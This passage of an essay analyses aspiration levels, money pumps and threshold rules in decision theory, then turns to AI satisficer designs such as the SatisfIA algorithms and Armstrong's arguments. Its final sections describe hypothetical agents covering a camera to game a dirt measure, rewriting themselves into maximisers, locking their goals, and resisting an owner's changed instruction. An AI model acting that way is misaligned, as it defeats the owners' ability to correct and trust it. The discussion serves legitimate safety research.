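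Critics of the essay replied that the policy amounts to completing one's preferences along the way. A man who has moved to San Diego and will never accept the worse-paid Boston job behaves from then on like someone who prefers San Diego. Others objected that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since existing theorems do link some kinds of good behaviour to some kinds of consistency. Gustafsson's book contains a different objection, that if the man has no preference between San Diego and the worse-paid Boston job, it is hard to see why departing from his policy would be irrational. Thornley can answer that the claim under attack is about what advanced AI systems will do, and a system could follow the policy whether or not reason requires it.

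In the discussion that followed, Thornley made a point that also applies to redescription. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it values the sequence of swaps. Nobody can tell which of these it cares about from the swaps alone.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data used to align AI systems with human values, because collectors usually make people state a preference between two options even when they can't compare them. A fully rational person may then appear only partly rational. Someone who can't rank two jobs but has to choose might pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an observer could mistake these arbitrary choices for a moving threshold.

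### A reason to control the threshold

An agent that really has preferences over histories can try to change its own threshold. The woman who foresees her habit consumes 12 units on day 1, while her naive counterpart, if she could divide the 63 units freely, would consume 21. The woman with foresight holds back partly to keep her later standard low, much as a shopper may avoid a shop to keep her expectations low.

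Other ways of controlling a threshold are less sensible. The worker whose aspiration level is the average of his old level and his last payoff might want to reach his level in as many periods as possible. On normal pay of 10 with a level of 10, he succeeds every time. A single bonus of 14 would raise his level to 12, and normal pay would never bring it back down to 10, so he would fail in every later period. He should therefore turn the bonus down. If he has already received it, he should throw away 2 of his next 10, because a payoff of 8 brings his level back to 10. Few workers would do either, which suggests that few have this preference.

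When the threshold depends on a rival's result, the same motive can harm other people. Suppose the agent holding a sure 10 expects its rival to finish with 12. Keeping the 10 guarantees that it falls short, and the gamble gives it only an even chance of reaching the threshold. It would rather pay up to 1 to make the rival finish with 9, since its remaining 9 would then reach the threshold for certain. The agent therefore has a reason to pay for sabotage if it cares about the rival's actual earnings, or for a lower report if it cares only about the reported figure. An exploiter who controls the report can charge up to 1 for lowering it, twice the 0.50 from the original pair of trades.

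This lets us test the defence. Someone who says that holding 10 is worse when a rival has 12 should be willing to give up something to avoid that situation, unless she objects to the means. If she would pay to gamble after hearing about the rival's 12, but would pay nothing beforehand to prevent it, her choices do not fit the preference that the redescription gives her.

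## Whether a fixed threshold escapes the pump

An agent that sets its threshold once and never changes it avoids these pumps if the threshold applies to its final total, but not if it applies the threshold to each decision separately. In either case, the agent must ignore useful news to keep its threshold fixed.

### A fixed threshold on the final total

If the level is fixed, the step function behind the threshold rule is an ordinary utility function of the agent's final total. Its expected value is the probability of reaching the level. Let p be that probability if the agent makes no more trades.

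The agent accepts a trade only if it does not lower p, its chance of success. Draws and other news can raise or lower p, but on average they leave it unchanged. For example, a draw that settles a 10 per cent chance raises it to certainty one time in ten and lowers it to zero nine times in ten. Judged from the start, no finite series of trades can therefore leave the agent with a lower chance of success, and so worse off by its own standard, than refusing every offer. The agent can still fail through bad luck.

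The same proof works for any fixed utility function of the final total, with expected utility in place of p. The agent needs consistent probabilities that take account of anything the exploiter's offers reveal, but it doesn't need to foresee later offers.

In the lottery-ticket pump, an agent with $50 and an aspiration level of $80 still swaps its money for a one-in-ten chance of $100. But if the level stays at $80, the agent refuses to sell the ticket for $5. The ticket is a poor bargain on average, but it raises the agent's chance of reaching $80 from zero to 10 per cent.

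Endless offers do require foresight, as in the earlier example where anyone who never stops accepting must return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson points out that an agent with foresight cannot be rationally required to accept every offer, because if it expected to accept them all, it would refuse the first.

A fixed threshold on the total can look like a moving one to an observer who sees only separate choices. Suppose a woman needs $100 from two choices, each between a sure $40 and an even chance of $80. Her best plan is to gamble exactly once. If she gambles first and wins, she should then take the sure $40, but if she takes $40 first, she should then gamble. Whether she should gamble on the second choice depends on how much she still needs after the first. Jarecki and Rieskamp, in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, found that people with minimum goals of this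 kind came close to the optimal plan.

### Losses that the agent does not mind

Fixing the level does not prevent the losses from ties described earlier. If an agent with $100 and a fixed level of $40 accepts any trade that it does not regard as worse, an exploiter can take its whole $60 surplus in a single trade. If the agent still faces a possible $30 bill, it will give up only $30, because it needs the other $70 to be sure of finishing with $40.

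Taking the surplus is not a money pump by Gustafsson's definition, since he counts only losses in something the agent cares about. But the loss may matter a great deal to someone else. A fund manager who cares only about returning at least $40 to a client could give away $60 of the client's money without minding.

Breaking ties in favour of more money protects the surplus but doesn't help an agent below its level, because any increase in its chance of success still outweighs any amount of money. With $35 and a level of $40, it would pay $34 for a one-in-a-million chance of reaching $40. Gustafsson calls a similar case "arbitrarily close to pure exploitation". It isn't quite a money pump because the agent gets a tiny chance of something it wants.

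A better remedy is to give every dollar some value. Suppose utility is 0.01 for each dollar, plus 1 for reaching the level. The agent with $100 then refuses to give away its surplus, and the agent with $35 pays $1 for a chance of reaching $40 only if the chance is at least about 1 per cent. The proof still applies, because utility is still a fixed function of the final total.

### Judging each decision separately

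Fixing a reference point gives no such protection to an agent that uses it to judge each decision in isolation, a habit called narrow bracketing. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, devised the standard example. In a later version, people face both of these decisions at once and know that the results will be added together:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
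|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | A: gain £2.40 | B: 25% chance of gaining £10, otherwise nothing |
| Decision 2 | C: lose £7.50 | D: 75% chance of losing £10, otherwise nothing |

With the square-root value function used earlier and a reference point fixed at zero, A has a value of 1.5 and B 0.8, so the agent picks A. C has a value of −5.5 and D −4.7, so it picks D. Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give the same chances of gaining £2.50 and losing £7.50, which is 10p better in both cases. Yet 60 per cent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose A and D with small real stakes, and 73 per cent did so with large hypothetical ones.

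Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment and found a lower rate with real stakes. They also showed some people the four possible combinations with the amounts already added up:

| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory, hypothetical stakes 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
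| Laboratory, small real stakes, combinations shown | 45 | 0% |
| US survey, large hypothetical stakes | 88 | 66% |
| US survey, large hypothetical stakes, combinations shown | 86 | 6% |

The falls to 0 and 6 per cent are strong evidence that people had not added up the decisions themselves. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people bracket narrowly in about 89 per cent of such decisions, although the estimate assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences. Narrow bracketing doesn't explain why, in another example, 29 per cent of people chose the inferior combination even when they could see the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for it.

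An agent that applies its threshold to the combined total chooses differently. If it wants at least to break even and the draws are independent, its best combination is B and D, which meets that goal 44 per cent of the time. A with D and B with C each meet it 25 per cent of the time, and A with C never does.

An exploiter can use an agent's narrow bracketing to cause it a certain loss. Suppose the agent holds gamble B and owes £7.50, which is equivalent to holding B and C. The exploiter offers to swap B for A and to replace the debt with D, and the agent accepts both offers. If one draw settles both gambles, so that B would have won exactly when D costs nothing, the agent ends up 10p worse off whatever the outcome.

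The loss can be much larger. With the square-root function, the agent would accept as little as 63p in place of B, and would take D to escape a sure loss of only £5.63. If the exploiter offers both swaps on these terms to an agent that holds B and owes £5.63, the agent loses £3.74 for certain.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the problem goes well beyond prospect theory. D is the same gamble as B with £10 subtracted from every outcome, yet the agent dislikes the risk in B and welcomes it in D. They show that whenever an agent's attitude to risk changes in this way, someone can construct a pair of decisions that traps the agent if it brackets narrowly. The only safe narrow bracketers are those who would pay the same amount to avoid a given risk however much is added to or subtracted from all its outcomes. Even a slight tendency to judge each decision separately can be enough for the trap to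 work.

### Probability weighting with a fixed reference point

Probability weighting does no harm to an agent that cares only about whether its final total reaches a fixed level. Decision weights rise with probability, so the option with the highest chance of success also has the highest weight. But once the agent distinguishes larger gains from smaller ones, an exploiter can pump it in the same way they could pump Barberis's casino gambler.

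Foresight would have saved that gambler, but Gustafsson describes a pump that also works on agents with foresight. In a version that uses the 1992 prospect-theory estimates, the agent holds a ticket that depends on two draws. The first has a 25 per cent chance of success, and if it succeeds, the second gives an 80 per cent chance of winning $45. The exploiter announces that he will offer a sure $30 for the ticket if the first draw succeeds.

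The agent knows that it will accept, because it will then value the $30 at 19.9 and the ticket at 17.3. If it does nothing now, it effectively has a 25 per cent chance of $30, which it values at 5.8. It values its original 20 per cent chance of $45 at 6.5, even after paying a 50-cent fee. So it pays the exploiter 50 cents to withdraw his later offer, and ends up with the ticket it could have kept for nothing by refusing the $30.

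### The cost of ignoring news

A threshold that protects an agent from exploiters can still lead it to choose badly if it is set too low or too high. Suppose an agent sets its threshold at 10 before it knows what it can get. If 20 turns out to be easy to get, the agent still stops at the first offer of 10. If the most it can get for sure is 8, it prefers a 1 per cent chance of 10, worth 0.10 on average, to the sure 8.

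If these two situations are equally likely, the agent gets 5.05 on average. If it moved its level to 20 in one case and 8 in the other, it would average 14. But an agent that cares only about reaching 10 would reject this change, because its chance of success would fall from 50.5 to 50 per cent, with 8 counting as a failure. An agent that welcomes the change must care about something else, such as having more money, and must have been using the threshold of 10 as a means to it.

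### Search with known and unknown prices

Economists treat thresholds this way when they study how people search for a good price or a job. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, show that if each search costs the same and the searcher's situation does not change, the best threshold equals the value of continuing to search. The searcher accepts anything at least that good and rejects the rest.

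For a shopper who knows the distribution of prices, the highest acceptable price R satisfies

c = ∫₀ᴿ F(p) dp

Here c is the cost of visiting another shop and F(p) is the share of shops that charge p or less. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the next shop's price would fall below R, counting any higher price as zero. Suppose prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and each visit costs $8. R is then $140, because the next shop has a 40 per cent chance of beating it, by $20 on average. The shopper's limit should stay at $140 however many high prices she sees, because they give her no new information about the other shops.

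Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, considers it absurd to assume that shoppers know the distribution of prices. If they learn about it as they search, the prices they accept should change. Suppose each shop charges either $60 or $100, and each visit costs $9. The shopper first thinks the two prices equally likely, and after k quotes of $100 in a row, she puts the chance that the next shop charges $60 at 1/(k + 2). After two quotes, she expects another visit to save her $10 on average, which is more than the visit costs, so she continues. After three, she expects it to save only $8, so she accepts the $100 price she had previously refused, even though what she wants hasn't changed.

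In Rothschild's model, shoppers generally accept more prices as they become discouraged, and every search ends after a limited number of visits. It can even be sensible for a shopper to accept a high price when she would have been right to reject a lower one. Suppose that every shop in one kind of town charges $120, while in another kind of town half the shops charge $100 and half charge $50. If each search costs $5, a shopper who doesn't know which kind of town she is in should accept $120, since every other shop must charge the same. But she should reject $100, because the next shop has an even chance of charging $50. Rothschild shows that accepting a higher price but rejecting a lower one is never optimal under one standard family of prior beliefs.

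A shop in the cheaper town could deceive her by quoting $120 and sell her something she would have refused at $100. Like the collector's loss on his painting, this would not show a fault in her preferences.

McMillan and Rothschild mention other good reasons for a threshold to move, such as a rise in search costs or, for a job seeker, having fewer working years left. A worker might therefore turn down a salary of $50,000 and later accept $45,000 without having been money-pumped.

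### Rules for updating, chosen in advance

An agent can respond to news by choosing at the outset how its level will move. For example, it could plan to aim for the highest sum that it can get for certain. The table compares this rule with never updating and with updating freely, where the agent adopts whatever level seems right at the time. The last column gives the result of the earlier pump, in which the agent held a sure 10 and heard that its rival had earned 12, then 9:

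| | 20 is easy to get | Only 8 for sure, or a 1% chance of 10 | Two reports about a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 10 | 0.10 on average | keeps 10 |
| Update by the rule above | 20 | 8 | keeps 10 |
| Update freely | 20 at best | 8 at best | can fall to 9.50 |

A rule chosen in advance escapes the pump only if it is the best available plan for a goal that stays fixed. Rothschild's rule meets this condition for a shopper who wants to keep the price plus her search costs as low as possible. An agent that decided at the outset to match its rival's latest reported earnings would still lose the same 0.50 to the exploiter.

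Under a plan chosen this way, the threshold can move a lot without exposing the agent to a pump. One of the plans the agent compares at the outset is to refuse every offer, so the best plan must be at least as good as that one. If the agent weights outcomes by their probabilities, the best plan also remains the best way to continue after each piece of news, as it did for the woman who foresaw her habit. Trades may still turn out badly, but an exploiter who knows no more than the agent cannot make it expect a worse result, by its own goal, than it would get by refusing every offer.

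### What keeps a threshold or a rule in place

Agents that expect to abandon their threshold can sometimes arrange in advance to prevent or penalise this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A worker can do something similar with a pension scheme that takes money from her pay, requires a month's notice to leave and penalises withdrawals. Such arrangements work only if the agent can't easily override them, as most people did with their trading limits.

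But binding also prevents sensible changes. A seller who forbids her agent to ever accept less than $10,000 may fail to sell her car if the best offer is $8,000. She would do better to bind him to a rule, such as refusing anything below $10,000 until March and then accepting $8,000.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that people often don't need such devices, because it can be rational to carry out a plan simply because one did well to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, called resolute choice, as holding that rational people deliberate in the way that best serves their concerns, even if this sometimes requires an action that does not. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he wanted plans to be defensible both when people make them and when they carry them out, because coordination over time saves resources that they value at both times.

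The ticket holder could use this defence. If it resolves to refuse the $30, it has no reason to pay the 50-cent fee. After a successful first draw, it has an 80 per cent chance of $45. Had it not trusted itself, it would have the same chance but 50 cents less. The resolution therefore benefits the ticket holder at both times.

Gustafsson objects that this argument may persuade the agent when it adopts the plan, but not when it has to carry the plan out. By then, its choice no longer affects the fee. The agent can have $30 for certain, and prefers that to the ticket. Gustafsson also maintains that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

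Sun disagrees in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, arguing that making a resolution gives a person an additional reason to act on it, much as making a promise does, even if temptation later changes their preferences. She tries to answer the usual objection that people could then make any action rational merely by resolving to do it.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how much McClennen's view may require. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before it is time to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink. McClennen holds that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink the toxin. Many people consider this conclusion a reason to reject his view.

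Michael Bratman, another philosopher who defends sticking to plans, asks whether a person who abandons a plan would regret it at the plan's end. His test separates good reasons for moving a threshold from bad ones. An agent that drops its threshold of 10 because of reports about a rival, and so pays 0.50 in fees, will probably wish it had kept to its plan. An agent that accepts 8 after learning it has almost no chance of 10 has little to regret.

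## AI agents designed to aim for an aspiration level

The builder of an AI agent can choose both its goal and the rule by which the goal moves. The goal is usually to maximise a quantity, such as a score or a profit. Some AI safety researchers would rather give the agent an aspiration level, because they doubt that anyone can specify a quantity that is safe to maximise. In *Informal introduction*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) argue that people have never agreed on universal values, that a formula for them might be impossible to compute, and that people might be unable to check whether an AI system was really following it.

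A flawed measure does more damage the harder an agent pursues it. A cleaning robot that must minimise the dirt its camera detects might cover the camera. An agent that needs only a moderate result has less reason to do this, but that benefit is lost if its aspiration level gradually rises or it replaces itself with a maximiser. Its owners then face the danger they meant to avoid while believing that they have a safer machine.

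### An algorithm for hitting a target on average

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project that designs AI agents to aim for an aspiration level. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes the project's basic design, in which the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given value. This requirement keeps the agent from going for the maximum, which a satisficer may still do because it needs at least the given value.

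A crude method would be to calculate the highest and lowest totals the agent could achieve on average, then choose randomly between maximising and minimising, with the odds set so that the average total meets the target. But an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might then cause either an ice age or runaway warming. Heitzig and colleagues therefore look for less extreme actions.

Their example is a household robot that fetches apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-in-three chance of arriving before closing time, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its aspiration is 2.5 apples.

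1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the robot calculates the range of average totals still attainable after each action.
2. It gives each action its own aspiration, which is the value in that action's range closest to 2.5.
3. It picks one action whose aspiration is at or below 2.5 and one whose aspiration is at or above it, then randomises between them so that the average is 2.5.
4. After acting, it sees where it has ended up and passes an adjusted aspiration to the new situation.

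| Action | Attainable average | Aspiration for this action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. If it picks the bus and staying at home, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus alone can deliver 2.5.

For the last step, let Q be the range for the chosen action, V the range in the new situation and E the action's aspiration. The new aspiration is

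E′ = V_min + λ(V_max − V_min), where λ = (E − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min)

The aspiration thus keeps its relative position as the range changes. For the bus, 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new aspiration is 3.75. It meets this aspiration by buying one pack with probability ¾ and two with probability ¼. If it arrives too late, it can't get any apples, so its aspiration is zero. Overall, it brings home no apples a third of the time, three half the time and six a sixth of the time, which averages 2.5.

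The rule works because each end of an action's range is the average, over the possible outcomes, of what the robot receives now plus the corresponding end of its new range. Keeping the same relative position therefore preserves the average. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the algorithm hits its target on average whenever the target was attainable at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct.

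This design does not remove extreme behaviour entirely. When the current aspiration lies outside an action's range, step 2 moves the aspiration to one end of that range. If the agent then takes that action, it acts as a pure maximiser or minimiser for the rest of the task. The robot that walks and always buys one pack is a harmless case. To avoid worse cases, Heitzig and colleagues suggest using narrower ranges based on more moderate plans.

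### Several goals at once

The apple robot would pay any price, because money is not part of its goal. An exploiter could charge it $100 a pack without lowering its expected number of apples. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) offer a way to prevent this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agent tracks several quantities, and the user specifies a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

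With more than one quantity, the attainable ranges become shapes with many corners. To simplify the calculation, the agent uses a simpler shape inside each one, a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner of the simpler shape is the average result of one reference plan. The agent then picks one action freely, along with others that can offset it in different directions. It shifts and shrinks the aspiration set to fit each action, and gives the freely chosen action the highest probability that keeps the average result acceptable.

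The agent can use safety rules to choose among the actions that meet its aspiration level. It could favour actions that resemble human behaviour, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause great disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising even these measures of safety, and suggest choosing partly at random among adequate actions.

Their algorithm also gives satisficers an upper limit during the task, though they start without one. Suppose the robot wants at least 2.5 apples on average, making its acceptable range 2.5 to 6. It could take the bus half the time and walk otherwise. The range for the bus is 2 to 4, and if the bus arrives on time, the algorithm then gives the robot a range of the same width, 3.5 to 5.5. The robot may then buy two packs at most five times in six, although buying two every time would have met its original goal.

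### Why this is not adaptation to past luck

In the bus example, good luck raises the aspiration from 2.5 to 3.75 and bad luck cuts it to zero. Unlike the moving levels in earlier sections, the original goal stays fixed at an average of 2.5. A robot that didn't adjust its aspiration at the market would buy one pack every time, because that is the closest it could get to 2.5. It would average only 2, so it has to adjust to meet its original goal.

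Past payoffs have no direct effect on the new aspiration. Suppose the robot has an aspiration of 5 and an even chance of receiving four apples as a gift on its way to a shop, where it can buy up to six. The average total it can attain ranges from 2 to 8, and 5 is halfway along that range. Its aspiration at the shop is therefore 3, halfway between 0 and 6, whether or not it received the gift. It ends up with seven apples or three, which averages 5. If the new aspiration were instead the average of the old aspiration and the last payoff, it would be 4.5 after the gift and 2.5 without it.

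Good luck one week can even lower the aspiration for the next. In Heitzig and colleagues' example, the household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so it sets the robot's aspiration at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the number still in stock. If a lucky trip leaves three apples more than the reserve, the next aspiration falls to 18.

An exploiter can still interfere by surprising the agent. Suppose the robot takes the bus expecting that it can buy at most two packs, but the merchant offers up to four. If the robot recalculates the range as 3 to 12 and keeps its relative position, its aspiration becomes 5.25. A merchant who did this every time would raise the robot's average total to 3.5, and the guarantee would fail because the robot's model was wrong.

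### Agents that learn

These algorithms assume that the agent already knows the odds. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) describes an attempt, during an internship that Heitzig supervised, to build agents that learn from experience. The agents showed promise when they had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, but did worse in a simulated boat race and a small grid world.

A maximiser only needs to learn which action is best, whereas these agents must learn how much reward each action gives. In one training run, an agent that underestimated its future rewards began each round with the actions that gave the most reward, overshot its target and then learned to avoid rewards late in the round. Subtracting each reward from the aspiration gave steadier results than rescaling, although it can leave an impossible target. For example, an agent that is aiming for 10 and unexpectedly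 receives 15 would then have to lose 5. Problems with learning were one reason the project turned to planning.

More recent learning agents aim for at least a certain level of payoff. The agent in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a neural network and stops exploring once it finds an action that exceeds its level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simpler version, which multiplies each action's share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall relative to the level. If the surplus is measured from the action's average payoff, this score equals Gilboa and Schmeidler's divided by the total number of trials, so both rules rank actions identically. In the 2026 experiments, exploration does not settle when the level is too high, as with Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent whose level stayed at 1,000. The experiments also examine adjusting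 the level from observations. Such tests show how well satisficers learn, but not whether an agent that could rewrite itself would remain a satisficer.

### Why an agent might lock its level

Suppose an agent follows the threshold rule with a level of 10, holds a sure 10, and foresees that its level will rise to 12. It expects that it will then swap the 10 for an even chance of 14 or nothing. Judged by its current level, that swap cuts its chance of success from 100 to 50 per cent, so it has a reason to prevent the rise.

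The agent can't pay for this out of the 10, because any fee would leave it below its level. If it had 10.50, it would pay up to 0.50. With exactly 10, it would instead accept a procedure that fixes the level but has a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything it owns, because that gives it a 60 per cent chance of success rather than 50.

This might lead a capable agent to either lock its threshold or become a maximiser. But the threshold rule is already a form of maximising, and locking the threshold doesn't make the agent less extreme. With a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it would still go to great lengths to reach 99.99 per cent.

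### Armstrong's argument about satisficers

The satisficer in Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) instead accepts any action whose expected utility reaches its aspiration level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its level is 9, it reaches that level once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can modify itself has an easy way to reach its aspiration level, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so it produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would. If the satisficer finds rewriting itself simpler than working out a complicated plan, it can make the change and leave the planning to its new self.

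A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to change itself to reach its target. Sally wants an average of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and take 10. She knows that as a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her average is 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take 10, for an average of 9, so she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

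Sally's case depends on applying the aspiration level to the average number of paperclips. If she instead used the threshold rule and needed at least 9 paperclips at the end, her chance of success would be one half either way. If she wanted as many paperclips as possible up to 9 and didn't value any beyond that, she would average 8.5 either way. She would have no reason to change in either case.

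Even when Sally applies the level to the average, she could plan to refuse the 9 and then do so. Armstrong added to his post that satisficers who choose whole plans would therefore act like maximisers in many situations. But as a reply points out, they can still break ties in their original way when several plans reach the level. With a level of 8.5, for example, Sally could plan to take the 9 and stop.

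The argument therefore shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, and occasionally necessary, but not that the satisficer will prefer it. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* draws a similar distinction. A satisficer is "reflectively consistent" because it approves of building another satisficer, but not "reflectively stable" because it may also approve of building a maximiser. Reflective consistency alone is therefore not enough to guarantee to an owner that a satisficer won't build a maximiser.

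Requiring the agent to stay above its level for ever does not provide that guarantee. If the agent that is 90 per cent sure it has ten paperclips counts them, its expected number either rises to 10 or falls to zero. One reply argues that under this requirement the agent would blind itself or turn itself off, because then it could not receive bad news.

### Targets with an upper limit

An upper limit rules out simply becoming a maximiser of the same quantity. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considers an agent that must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and somebody will remove one at random before it chooses. Suppose it has to fix its choices beforehand:

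| Remaining actions | Cyclic choices | A maximiser's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 and 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 8.33 |

The cyclic choices average 5, which is within the agent's target range of 4 to 6. Every consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average below 4 or above 6, so an agent that does not randomise can meet its goal only by choosing in the kind of cycle that money pumps exploit. An exploiter could charge for these choices, but the agent would tolerate only an average loss of less than 1, because a larger loss would take its average below 4. The agent could also avoid the cycle by tossing a coin each time, which gives the same average of 5.

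If the agent can wait to see which action disappears, it takes the 5 when it can and otherwise tosses a coin between 0 and 10. But if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, it cannot meet its target when only 0 and 4 remain. It then has a reason to change itself in advance so that its choices average to its target across all three cases. A reply calls the design highly unstable because such an agent will usually turn itself into something else. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong notes that an agent with an upper and a lower limit could also become a maximiser of a different function that rewards it only for landing in the acceptable range.

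An agent can also stay within an upper limit while using an extreme plan, if it uses the plan only some of the time. The apple robot could reach its average of 2.5 by building a maximiser that would bring home six apples and switching it on five times in twelve. Jacobs and colleagues want designers to hard-code the decision algorithm so that maximising cannot emerge through training. They acknowledge that an agent might still get others to maximise for it, but leave that problem outside the project's current scope.

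### Naive, resolute and indifferent agents

The argument for locking the level assumes that the agent foresees the rise to 12 and judges the result by its present standard. A naive agent doesn't foresee the rise, so it does nothing to prevent it and later takes the gamble. A resolute agent keeps its 10 even when its level is 12, so it doesn't need to pay for a lock if it is right to trust its resolve.

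An agent that wants its later self to succeed by whatever standard it then has would also want to prevent the rise to 12, because at that level it has at best an even chance of success. But it would rather lower the level to zero than keep it at 10, because it could then never fail, and its owner would be left with an agent that was satisfied with doing nothing.

An agent that is indifferent to its later success won't pay to keep or change its aspiration level. An exploiter can therefore move the level, but the owner can also correct it. If a household decides that it needs 12 apples instead of 10, a robot that tries to keep its level has a reason to resist the new instruction. In Heitzig and colleagues' framework, the user sets a new aspiration for each task, and the robot's goal covers only the current task. The robot therefore has no reason to resist a new number for the next task, whether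 it comes from the owner or an impersonator.
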